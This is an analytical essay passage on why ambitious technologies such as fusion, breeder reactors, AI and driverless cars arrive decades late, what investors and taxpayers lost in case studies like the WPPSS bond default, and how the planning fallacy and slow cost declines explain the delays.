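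None of these studies scored ambitious technologies as a separate group with a consistent test, so there is no reliable figure for how often they arrive late. The rate is probably higher than for ordinary technologies, but lower than the famous list suggests.

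## What happened to investments that depended on early arrival

A technology that arrives twenty years late lowers its forecaster's accuracy score and costs investors money, even if it eventually does everything its developers promised.

### The cost of delay alone

Money due later is worth less today, because money in hand could earn interest in the meantime. At an interest rate r, a payment of V due in t years has a present value of

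V ÷ (1 + r)^t.

At a discount rate of 8% a year, $100 expected in 10 years is worth $46 today, but only $10 if it arrives in 30 years. An investor who paid $46 and waited the full 30 years would still get the $100, but would earn 2.6% a year instead of 8%. Delay costs less when rates are low. At 3%, the same delay cuts the present value from $74 to $41.

Borrowing makes a delay much worse. Suppose the investor borrowed the $46 at 8% and let the interest build up. After 10 years the debt would be $100, and the expected payment would just cover it. After 30 years the debt would be $466, but the payment would still be $100.

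Income during the wait raises the investment's present value. If the investment also paid $3.23 a year, about 7% of the original stake, for the full 30 years, its present value would be back to $46. A modest side business can therefore make up for a very long delay.

An investor can also sell before anyone notices that the date is slipping. After five years, with arrival still expected in year 10, the claim to $100 would sell for $68, earning the seller the full 8% a year. The buyer would have paid $68 for a claim actually worth $15.

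These sums are correct only if the technology is as valuable when it arrives as investors had hoped. In several of the cases below, by the time it arrived, people no longer wanted it or something cheaper had already replaced it.

### Government programmes

The Mirror Fusion Test Facility at Livermore, California, was the largest construction project its laboratory had completed by the mid-1980s. A mirror machine holds plasma in a straight cylinder and uses stronger magnetic fields at the ends to stop it escaping. Construction began in 1977, and engineers later enlarged the design. *Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)*, a conference paper written during construction, forecast that the machine would start operating in 1988 and come close to scientific break-even.

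Builders finished the machine in 1986, at a cost to taxpayers of $372 million according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. Soon afterward, the Department of Energy mothballed it without ever turning it on, so no one learned whether it would have worked. Livermore attributes this to falling budgets and fading interest in new energy sources. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* adds that the department thought tokamaks more promising. Three years later, Livermore's staff were dismantling the machine for a laboratory that would test materials for ITER. The magnets they reused were worth $11 million, which is 3% of the cost, or 4% using The Scientist's lower figure of $246 million.

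The case for building the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee depended on forecasts of how many other reactors the country would build. A breeder turns common uranium, which most reactors can't use as fuel, into plutonium, and can make more fuel than it burns. Breeders are worth the extra expense only if ordinary reactor fuel is scarce. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission projected 1,000 American reactors by 2000 and expected affordable uranium to run short, according to *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019). The country ended up with 103 reactors, and uranium stayed plentiful. Sokolski worked in Washington to kill the project, so he is not a neutral source, but the reactor count is not in dispute.

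The first cost estimate for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor was $400 million, and electricity companies offered to pay $257 million of it. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) reported that the estimate had reached $3.6 billion by December 1982, excluding the plutonium to fuel the reactor. The companies' original offer, 64% of the first estimate, would have covered only 7% of the later one. Taxpayers were liable for nearly all the increase.

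In 1979 GAO warned that nobody could easily predict when commercial breeders would be needed, given the uncertainty about electricity demand and uranium. It added that cancelling the project might waste much of the $674 million already spent. The Carter administration had by then postponed the date for breeders to about 2020, partly because it expected more uranium and less demand. GAO criticised that decision for relying on uncertain data. Work continued, and by the end of 1980 the project had spent about $1 billion and needed another $2.2 billion, according to GAO. In 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding.

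GAO (1982) put total American spending on this type of breeder, including Clinch River, at about $6 billion from 1966 to fiscal 1981. The money paid for a good deal of research, but no commercial breeder followed.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, a plan to build intelligent computers, ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost the government about $400 million. Its researchers built machines with many processors working in parallel to draw logical inferences. The machines ran, but ordinary computers had become fast and cheap by then, and few companies wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the trade ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project's main lasting benefit was probably the training it gave its researchers.

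The American programme, Strategic Computing, spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, promised a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour. DARPA soon gave up on the vehicle and shifted its focus to faster computers.

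However, the programme had also paid for general research on parallel computing, speech and vision. Some of this money went to Carnegie Mellon University, where a small neural network was steering a van by the end of the decade. Neither DARPA nor the Japanese ministry got the machines it had planned, but both had funded research on many problems and other people could use the results, whereas Livermore had put $372 million into one machine.

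### The fixed-price reactors

In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt. It was the first American reactor that a utility chose purely because it looked cheaper than coal. Under such "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer designed and built the whole plant and paid for any cost overrun.

When General Electric set its prices, it assumed that large reactors would be much cheaper per kilowatt than small ones and that builders would improve with practice. It offered a 300-megawatt plant for $45.6 million, or $152 per kilowatt, and a 1,000-megawatt plant for $103 million, or $103 per kilowatt. Nobody had yet built a 1,000-megawatt plant. Karl Cohen, the company's leading nuclear expert, suggested solving the problems at each size before moving to the next, according to Wise (2024) in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*,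 but his managers didn't take the advice.

*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) compared what utilities paid for 13 turnkey plants with a later estimate of what the plants cost to build.

| Manufacturer | Plants | Utilities paid ($ million) | Estimated cost ($ million) | Estimated loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 7 | 773 | 1,381 | 608 |
| Westinghouse | 6 | 478 | 949 | 471 |
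| Total | 13 | 1,251 | 2,330 | 1,079 |

These loss estimates are "educated guesses" at best, because the cost model behind them had not been very accurate before. But executives at Westinghouse and General Electric also indicated a combined loss of around $1 billion, and General Electric admitted in its 1966 and 1967 annual reports that the contracts were hurting its earnings.

According to one account, General Electric knew it would lose money on Oyster Creek and hoped to break even after three plants. In this account, General Electric and Westinghouse stopped offering fixed prices in 1966, when they saw how high costs were going. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the manufacturers saw this coming. Westinghouse blamed much of its overrun on labour costs, which rose by about 5% a year before 1967 and 30% a year afterwards. The manufacturers had withdrawn the fixed-price contracts before that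 increase, so they probably had no better warning than their customers.

Montgomery and Quirk suggest that the contracts were in effect demonstration projects that the manufacturers funded. Annual orders for American reactors rose from three in 1962 to 38 in 1972, and most went to General Electric and Westinghouse. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), which counts 14 turnkey plants, says the contracts made both companies industry leaders despite the losses.

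The utilities that bought turnkey plants did best. They paid a little over half what their reactors cost, and nine of the 13 were still running in 2025. The utilities that ordered next expected similar prices but had no guarantee. Their reactors cost two to three times as much, and this time the utilities had to cover the difference.

### Who paid for the cancelled reactors

By the end of 1982, American utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, which made up 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered. They had already spent about $10 billion on these reactors, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The usual reasons for cancelling were slower growth in electricity demand and difficulty raising money.

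State regulators decided how to divide the losses. Most often they let a utility recover its spending from customers over about ten years, but without earning a return on the unrecovered balance. At 8% interest, ten yearly payments of $10 have a present value of only $67, so the shareholders of a utility that spent $100 lose about a third before tax. The utility could also deduct the whole loss from its taxable income.

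For a typical ten-year case, the Energy Information Administration estimated that investors bore 28% of the cost, customers 30% and taxpayers 43% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The shares depend on the discount rates, but investors paid less than half in every version the agency tried. The agency pointed out that most of the cost had fallen on people with little or no control over the decision to build. Utility managers could therefore risk a good deal of other people's money on fast growth in demand.

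Some of the largest losses came later, including $2.5 billion at Marble Hill in Indiana, $4 billion at Midland in Michigan and $6 billion at Bellefonte in Alabama (POWER, 2018).

### The Washington Public Power default

In the early 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), a joint agency of local public utilities in the north-western United States, set out to build five reactors. The region's utilities expected electricity use to keep growing by 7% a year, but it grew by about 4%. In 1974 they forecast that the region would need an average of 19,199 megawatts in 1981–82. It used 15,105, according to Financial History (2022), so the forecast was 27% too high. The forecasters had mostly added up figures from more than 115 customers.

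The estimated construction cost of the five plants also rose, from $7 billion in the mid-1970s to $24 billion by 1982, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Part of that increase went into electricity prices, which slowed demand further.

Plants 4 and 5 were the worst affected. WPPSS sold bonds to pay its entire share of their costs, including the interest on earlier bonds. Between February 1977 and March 1981, it raised $2.25 billion in 14 sales, as much as the original estimate for finishing both plants. By then one plant was 16% complete and the other 11%, and the estimate had climbed to almost $12 billion.

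WPPSS had reason to expect its plants to exceed their budgets. Its managers set "tight but attainable" budgets because they believed a generous budget would encourage overspending. In late 1977 its staff began calculating the chance of meeting those budgets, and the first results showed that it was low. The budgets for the year from July 1980 had a 20% chance of being met, and WPPSS did not tell buyers of the next bonds for plants 4 and 5. In November 1980 a quick review found that the five plants would need another $4.4 billion. The managing director rejected the figure and announced an increase of $1.38 billion. These details come from the SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions in Washington* (1988).

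WPPSS cancelled both plants in January 1982. The bonds still seemed safe because 88 utilities had signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which obliged them to pay whether or not the plants produced electricity. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that many of those utilities had lacked the legal power to sign. Later rulings released the others, and WPPSS defaulted on all $2.25 billion of the bonds, then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

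The bondholders sued nearly everyone involved. The settlements came to more than $580 million, plus nearly $107 million that the judge had approved earlier, according to the United States District Court, D. Arizona's *In Re Wash. Public Power Supply Sys. SEC. Lit* (1989). The total is about 31% of the bonds' face value, before legal fees. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* reports that bondholders got back about 10 cents on the dollar. This lower figure may also count interest, since the utilities had owed $7 billion in principal and interest over 30 years, and $687 million is about 10% of that.

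Plants 1, 2 and 3 had the same builder and relied on the same demand forecasts, but their bondholders lost nothing. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams, had agreed to pay those bonds out of its own revenue. Only plant 2 ran, but Bonneville kept paying for all three. Its average wholesale price quadrupled between 1979 and 1983. Because of the guarantee, electricity customers bore the loss on about $6.2 billion of bonds instead of investors.

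### AI computers and driverless cars

In the early 1980s most American AI researchers wrote programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies that grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold computers designed to run it quickly. The machines cost tens of thousands of dollars each but sold well while companies were buying expert systems, and Symbolics reached annual sales of around $100 million in the mid-1980s.

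The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. By then, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp nearly as well for much less money, and many customers were losing interest in expert systems. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993. Both companies had customers before better AI arrived, but their machines were useful for little except running Lisp. Later AI needed enormous computing power and hardly any Lisp, so waiting longer would not have saved the product.

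The driverless car companies lost far more, and most of the money came from large parent companies. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, a year after Ford's taxis were due, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise between 2016 and 2024. When it gave up on taxis, it moved many of Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance features for ordinary cars.

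Uber and Lyft sold their driverless car projects. Uber handed its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora in 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Investors had valued the division at $7.25 billion the year before. Lyft sold its division to Toyota for $550 million in 2021.

None of these losses bankrupted a parent company, because each had other income and had spent mainly its own and its shareholders' money. But the parents could stop funding the work whenever they lost patience. Waymo faced much the same delays as Cruise and had no better source of income, but Alphabet funded it until it had a large taxi service. General Motors closed Cruise after one bad accident and years of heavy losses, when driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several cities.

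### Private fusion up to 2026

Fusion companies are the largest current test of whether private investors can wait. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building the SPARC tokamak, has raised $4 billion, including $1 billion in August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026), the company says its $4 billion is about 30% of all the money fusion companies have raised, which implies a total of roughly $13 billion. The company plans to supply electricity from a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia in the early 2030s.

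Nearly all of this is shareholders' money, so a late plant would not cause a default, but it would still be expensive. Investors in young companies often want returns of about 25% a year, because most such companies fail. At that rate, a five-year delay removes 67% of the present value of a payment, compared with 32% at a rate of 8%.

Some of the companies also earn revenue in the meantime. Commonwealth has supplied superconducting magnets to other fusion projects, and TAE Technologies, founded in 1998, used its particle-beam technology to start a cancer-treatment business. These sales are small compared with the billions invested. If the plants come many years late, most of the companies will need to ask their investors for money several more times.

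### Investments that paid despite the delay

Mobileye, an Israeli company, made money from driverless technology years before the cars arrived. It sold cameras and chips that warn drivers of a collision or help them stay in lane. The same work would be useful in a driverless car, but carmakers wanted it immediately. Intel bought Mobileye for $15.3 billion in 2017, when optimism about driverless cars was near its peak. Shareholders who sold to Intel earned a large return without driverless cars having to arrive first.

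SoftBank also sold in time. The Japanese investor put $900 million into the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2018, plus a smaller amount in a later funding round. It made a profit in March 2022 by selling its stake for $2.1 billion to General Motors, which was still hopeful about driverless taxis. General Motors closed Cruise less than three years later.

Insurance companies bought WPPSS bonds heavily at first but played a smaller part after 1979, as the projects' problems grew. Unit investment trusts, which buy a fixed set of bonds and sell shares in it, mostly to individuals, took their place. The trusts competed on yield, and WPPSS paid unusually high interest. The trusts eventually held about a quarter of the bonds for plants 4 and 5. In late 1979, one trust's managers discussed stopping but kept buying, worried that their yield would fall behind their rivals' and that investors might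 notice and the market might collapse. Moody's and Standard & Poor's left their ratings at A1 and A+ throughout the four years of sales.

Owners converted a few failed projects to other uses. Cincinnati Gas & Electric had spent $1.6 billion on its Zimmer reactor, which was 97% finished, when it decided to turn the site into a coal plant. The Midland nuclear project became a gas-fired plant in 1990. Conversion saved the turbines, buildings and power lines, though the owners had to spend a great deal more to use them.

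### What went with heavy losses

The table compares the main cases. The sums are not adjusted for inflation, so the older ones look smaller than they were in real terms.

| Investment | Sum | Assumed date or condition | Outcome | Who bore the loss | What kept its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror fusion machine | $372 million | Running in 1988 | Never turned on | US taxpayers | $11 million of magnets |
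| Clinch River breeder | At least $1 billion | Scarce uranium, 1,000 reactors by 2000 | Cancelled in 1983 | Mostly US taxpayers | Some research |
| Fifth Generation | About $400 million | 1992 | Machines nobody needed | Japanese taxpayers | Trained researchers |
| Strategic Computing | About $1 billion | About 1993 | Main machines abandoned | US taxpayers | Computing and vision research |
| 13 fixed-price reactors | $1.08 billion lost (estimate) | Competitive price within a few plants | Worked, far over cost | General Electric and Westinghouse | The reactors and a leading market position |
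| 100 cancelled reactors | About $10 billion | Fast growth in demand | Cancelled by 1982 | Taxpayers, customers and investors | A few sites |
| WPPSS plants 4 and 5 | $2.25 billion | 7% yearly growth in demand | Default in 1983 | Bondholders | $687 million in settlements |
| WPPSS plants 1 to 3 | $6.2 billion | 7% yearly growth in demand | One of three finished | Electricity customers | One working reactor |
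| Argo AI | $2.7 billion (Ford's write-off) | 2021 | Closed in 2022 | Ford and Volkswagen | Some staff and technology |
| Cruise | Over $10 billion | 2019 | Closed in 2024 | Mostly General Motors | Driver-assistance work |
| Private fusion | About $13 billion | Mostly the 2030s | Not yet known | Not yet known | Magnets and other side products |

The heaviest losses usually came from projects that had a single use and earned nothing until they were finished. A research programme that stops partway has at least published some papers, but a partly built reactor produces no electricity. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, work on WPPSS plant 1 stopped when the plant was about 60% complete and $2.1 billion had been spent.

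Debt is less clearly a cause of large losses. Cruise lost more than WPPSS plants 4 and 5 without relying on debt, and nobody borrowed specifically for the mirror machine. But debt turned a delay into a crisis for WPPSS, because interest kept adding to the bill and it had to sell new bonds to pay for the old ones. Debt also gave the builders money to continue when they should probably have stopped. Six reactors owned by public utilities, including WPPSS 4 and 5, accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion spent on reactors cancelled by 1982. Private utilities had more trouble raising money, which may have forced them to cancel sooner.

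A fixed date did harm mainly when investors had also committed to keep paying. The Japanese government stopped funding the Fifth Generation project when it reached its fixed end date. General Electric and Westinghouse had promised to build reactors at a fixed price, so they had to finish them whatever the cost. Both companies survived because they sold many other products.

Eleven investments are too few to show how much any one of these features matters. They were chosen for their good records, which favors spectacular failures because those are more likely than quiet successes to lead to court cases and audits. The features also tend to occur together, since a large single-purpose plant usually needs borrowed money and earns nothing until it opens. Lateness was also rarely the only cause of failure. WPPSS might have avoided default if the court had upheld its contracts, though its customers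 would then have paid $7 billion for two plants that never ran.

A fair test would follow every investment of a certain kind. American reactor orders come closest, because the Energy Information Administration counted cancellations as a share of all orders. Even there, 55% of the capacity ordered had not been cancelled by the end of 1982, and many of the remaining plants went on to produce electricity for forty years or more.

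## Why some technologies run decades late

A technology can miss its forecast date because it developed unusually slowly or because the date was far too early. There are five common explanations. Early demonstrations may leave out the hardest part of the job. People may underestimate how long their own projects will take. Researchers and companies may promise early dates to win funding. They may also make forecasts that depend on money or demand that never comes. Finally, large machines built on site tend to get cheaper slowly, so they may work for decades before they can compete on price.

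### What a demonstration leaves out

Bar-Hillel, the machine translation sceptic, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any early success is progress towards the final goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) argues that calling something a first step already assumes that a successful last step exists. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared early claims about AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

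If this explains the delays, most of the lost time should fall between the demonstration and the working product, and the obstacle should be something the demonstration did not attempt. Machine translation fits well, since the 1954 program only had to translate sentences its developers had prepared. Driverless cars fit too. Dickmanns's van drove itself on a motorway 33 years before Waymo opened its taxi service near Phoenix, and it never had to handle passengers or city streets.

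Fusion experiments have also left out much of what a power plant must do. Just before it closed, the JET tokamak set a record by releasing 69 megajoules of fusion energy. A plant with a fusion power of 1 gigawatt would have to release that much about every 0.07 seconds, all day. According to Physics World, JET lacked many features that a power plant needs, and instabilities in its plasma occasionally melted parts of the machine.

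Fusion researchers don't agree on which remaining problem is hardest. When Gizmodo asked several of them why fusion is always ten years away, one blamed the difficulty of making all the systems work together under extreme conditions, and another blamed materials. According to Physics World, in August 2026 a group including the MIT engineer Dennis Whyte proposed an "economic Q", which, unlike the ordinary Q, includes cost and must exceed 1 for a plant to be viable.

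But some first steps did lead to the goal, sometimes quickly. Fermi's team produced a chain reaction in 1942, and Calder Hall was generating electricity 14 years later. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through moves, as the chess programs of the 1950s had done, but enormously faster. Mitchell's examples of overrated first steps include GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. That example now looks weaker, because larger models of the same general kind can do much that GPT-3 could not.

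How soon a technology follows its demonstration seems to depend on whether the demonstration tested the main uncertainty. Fermi's reactor showed that people could start and control a chain reaction, and engineers already knew how to turn heat into electricity. The 1954 translation program didn't have to handle the ambiguous words found in ordinary text, which turned out to be the main problem. A forecaster can list what the finished product must do and cross off what the demonstration did, but the list may omit hard parts that no one has recognized yet. Even a complete list doesn't show how long the remaining work will take.

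### Underestimating one's own project

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect your own project to go better than similar projects have gone. Kahneman's textbook team is one example. In an experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

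The largest collection of evidence on big projects comes from the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects in 23 categories with their budgets at the final decision to build. The table shows 11 of the categories, with costs adjusted for inflation.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
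|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The true overruns are probably larger, because organisations that keep good records and share them tend to be better managed than most.

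All 23 categories went over budget on average, as one would expect from the planning fallacy. But optimism can't explain why nuclear plants overran by 120% and solar farms by 1%, unless solar developers are much less optimistic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small part many times, while most nuclear plants have a design specific to their site. This is a change of emphasis for Flyvbjerg. In his earlier work, as summarised in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), he attributed overruns to the people involved and held that the details of each project hardly mattered.

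The modularity theory is plausible, but the test of it is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The team wanted to measure how modular each type of project was, but instead divided the types into two groups. IT projects differ in that a few extreme overruns account for most of the excess cost. If the 82% of IT projects that stayed within 50% of their budgets came in on budget on average, the other 18% must have cost about five times their estimates.

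Planners can correct for optimism by using a reference class of past projects, but the correction may be too small. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes a forecast that gave the Edinburgh tram line an 80% chance of costing no more than £400 million. The line opened in 2014, three years late and on a shortened route, at a cost of £776 million. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) adopts the method for fusion, but has to take its reference class from other kinds of megaproject.

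Schedules matter more than budgets here, but ordinary overruns are too small to explain the famous delays. The average energy project finishes almost two years late, according to Boston University. The next table compares the time forecasters allowed with the time the work took, counting from the date of the forecast or, for the reactors, from the start of construction.

| Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken | Ratio |
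|---|---|---|---|
| Public rides in driverless cars (Google, 2012) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| American reactors begun in 1970–71 (average) | 4.9 | 11 | 2.2 |
| ITER's first operation (2006) | 10 | 28 (expected) | 2.8 |
| Fusion electricity (a strict reading of Bhabha, 1955) | 20 | At least 71 | At least 3.6 |
| Chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Rough translation for anyone online (Dostert, 1954) | 5 | 43 | 8.6 |
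| Break-even with lasers (US officials, 1975) | 3 | 47 | 16 |

The students' theses took 1.6 times as long as expected, and the reactors took roughly twice as long. The planning fallacy could therefore account for most of Google's delay, but it would have stretched Simon's ten years to only about twenty, and the actual time was forty. The forecasts with the highest ratios were for things nobody yet knew how to build, so the forecasters had missed whole problems as well as underestimating the work they knew about.

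### Promises made to win funds

Sociologists of technology have studied forecasts as a way of raising money and recruiting allies. In *Promising Technology* (1993), the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers say that something will be possible, and a funder pays for the work. Other groups then plan around it, and soon the researchers have to deliver what they had only suggested. Anyone who drops out appears to be falling behind. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) adds that expectations give people roles and duties, and that those closest to the research are often less certain than those who rely on its promises.

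If forecast dates are too early because forecasters have something to sell, those forecasters should give earlier dates than their colleagues do, and the dates should be soon enough that a funder would wait for them. The AI forecasts are roughly consistent with this. In 1960 Simon publicly forecast human-level AI within twenty years, but only about a quarter of the computer scientists polled in 1972 expected it within twenty years of the poll.

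Most venture capital funds last about ten years, so a fusion company that promised electricity in 2060 would have trouble raising money from them. In 2022, about three in four fusion companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s. *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Banks, 2026) reports that by July 2026 about 70% still expected to sell electricity by the 2030s, and that private investment in the industry had jumped by $4.5 billion. An industry that was on schedule would also keep forecasting the 2030s, so these figures don't prove that the need to raise money shapes the forecasts. DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, links part of the current enthusiasm to hopes that fusion will power AI data centres.

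Financial motives can't fully explain forecasts that are too early, because people with nothing to sell make them too. Kahneman's colleagues wrote their estimates privately, and Hinton was not raising money from hospitals. General Electric and Westinghouse surely did not expect to lose as much as they did on their fixed-price reactors. The clearest evidence of deliberate understatement of costs comes from WPPSS, whose managers kept budgets that their own staff had calculated they would probably exceed.

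Promised dates can also be too early without anyone lying. If ten teams honestly estimate when they could finish a reactor, and some guess too early and others too late, a funder who picks the team with the earliest date will usually pick one that guessed too early.

A promise can then lengthen the wait by tying people to the wrong goal, which was Bar-Hillel's complaint about fully automatic translation.

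### Conditions that failed

Some forecasts depended on conditions that were never met. ERDA's 1976 plan for a fusion reactor by 1998 is the best example, because it stated its budget in advance and Congress provided only 29% of it. If missing money usually caused long delays, projects that got their money should have arrived roughly on time, as the Apollo programme did. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing by the end of the decade, Congress paid for it, and astronauts landed in 1969.

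Other well-funded projects, including laser fusion and General Motors' driverless taxis, still ran late. Unlike them, Apollo relied mostly on physics that engineers already understood, which may be why money was enough.

A technology can stall for lack of demand as well as lack of funding, as breeder reactors did in the United States. Breeders were technically possible, and Russia has run a large one since 1980. They are not late in the same sense as fusion, because the uranium shortage they were meant to solve did not occur.

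Forecasts that depend on several conditions are less likely to come true than they seem. If a date depends on five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A planner who quotes only the date leaves out the conditions it depends on.

### Machines that get cheaper slowly

A technology can work and still be too expensive to use widely. Analysts describe how quickly costs fall with an experience rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. With an experience rate r and a starting cost C, the cost after d doublings is

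C × (1 − r)^d.

Small differences in the rate greatly change how many units must be built to halve the cost. The right-hand column below shows that number, starting from a single unit.

| Experience rate | Cost left after ten doublings | Units needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | Over 20 billion |
| 5% | 60% | About 11,700 |
| 8% | 43% | About 320 |
| 20% | 11% | 9 |
| 23% | 7% | 7 |

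Ten doublings from one plant makes 1,024 plants, more than all the fission power reactors ever built. A solar factory can make 1,024 panels very quickly.

Fusion has no power plants from which to measure an experience rate, so Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimated one indirectly in *Nature Energy* (2026). In other technologies, costs tend to fall more slowly when the units are large, the design is complex and each site needs its own version. The researchers asked fusion experts to judge future power plants on these features, then compared the answers with technologies whose experience rates are known. They estimated a rate of 2% to 8%, while earlier studies had usually assumed 8% to 20%. The rate is 23% for solar modules and 2% for fission.

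Another study from 2026 gives much higher experience rates, but these are the rates implicit in past cost projections. Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Too cheap to meter? A stochastic analysis of projected future fusion costs*, collected projections from 56 sources published between 1975 and 2024. They repeatedly drew one estimate for a first plant and one for a tenth, and calculated the experience rate that would connect them. The average was 19.5% for magnetic fusion, 30% for inertial fusion and 20.7% for designs that combine the two. Böhnlein and colleagues call these rates infeasible when compared with the record of fission.

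For magnetic fusion, the average projected cost is $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars. Going from one plant to ten is 3.3 doublings, so each doubling has to cut the cost by about 20%. The first-plant average includes some unusually high figures for ITER and a planned Chinese machine, which raise the implied rate. The rates for the other designs are less certain because there were no estimates for their first plants, so the team added 30% to the magnetic figures for inertial fusion and 50% for the combined designs.

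At an experience rate of 5%, the middle of Tang's range, the tenth magnetic fusion plant would cost about $10,600 per kilowatt instead of $6,086. That is slightly more than Vogtle 3, an expensive American fission reactor.

Even a rate above Tang's range might not make early fusion plants competitive. In *Can Fusion Energy be cost-competitive and commercially viable?*, Lindley, Roulstone and colleagues (2023) assumed a rate of 10%, which makes the tenth plant 30% cheaper than the first. They still expected electricity from early tokamaks to cost more than $150 per megawatt-hour, and thought fusion would need to cost about $80 to $100 to compete after 2040. They thought designs that run longer between repairs and turn more of their heat into electricity were more promising.

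Fusion companies reject Tang's conclusion. Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems said that the researchers had no connection with fusion and never spoke to industry leaders, according to *Zap Energy*, a summary by C3, an American conservative climate group. MIT Technology Review reported that the researchers interviewed experts from private companies, so his second complaint is doubtful unless he meant only chief executives. Anthony Pancotti, a co-founder of Helion, said he "absolutely" believes that fusion can compete on cost. Helion could make a somewhat better objection, since the study covered magnetic and laser fusion and Helion's pulsed machine is neither.

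Andrew Holland, who runs the fusion industry's trade association, says in *Betting on Fusion* that electricity use is growing again in rich countries and that some customers have signed contracts at prices above today's marginal cost because they need the power. Such buyers could pay for the first few plants, but probably not for the hundreds that a low experience rate would require.

Slow cost declines explain fission well, because reactors arrived on time but never reached the low price forecast for them. They can't explain fusion's delay so far, because nobody has built a first plant whose cost could fall. If Tang is right, fusion faces a second delay after that plant opens. Slow cost declines explain little about late software technologies such as machine translation, because another copy cost almost nothing once the software was good enough.

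### How long technologies usually take

Some of the famous delays seem less strange when compared with technologies that aren't remembered as late, which can also take decades to spread. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) traced roughly a dozen technologies, including power stations and household products, from invention to widespread use. The process took from about 20 years to almost 70.

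*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long after invention 15 technologies came into use in each of 166 countries, using data from two centuries. The average was 45 years. Steamships and motor ships took over a century on average, while personal computers and mobile phones took less than twenty years. Newer technologies have generally spread faster. The 45-year average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the wait in the places where inventions usually start.

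Both samples include only technologies that succeeded, so they give a sense of how long success normally takes, but not of how often technologies with long waits never succeed. Machine translation took an ordinary length of time, but Dostert's forecast of three to five years was extraordinarily short. Someone in 1954 who knew only that new technologies take 20 to 70 years to become widespread would have expected everyday use between 1974 and 2024. It came between 2006 and 2016.

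Similarly, the first driverless taxis opened to the public 33 years after Dickmanns's motorway drive, and they are not yet in wide use. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years was even more extreme, because it required a whole range of inventions in about the time that the fastest single technology in Gross's sample took.

Fission was quick by these standards. By 1980, 38 years after the first chain reaction, reactors were supplying about a tenth of American electricity.

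Fusion is harder to compare with the technologies in Gross's sample because it has no obvious date of invention. If the count starts in 1951, when the US government began funding research, fusion has gone 75 years without a working product, longer than any technology in the sample took to reach widespread use. If it starts with the successful laser experiment of 2022, widespread use any time between about 2042 and 2090 would be normal.

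## Turning a long wait into a probability

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and they haven't succeeded yet. We can use a rule from the eighteenth century to estimate, from those seventy years of failure, the probability that the next ten will fail too. But the estimate depends heavily on choices that we can't settle from the history of failure.

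### Laplace's rule of succession

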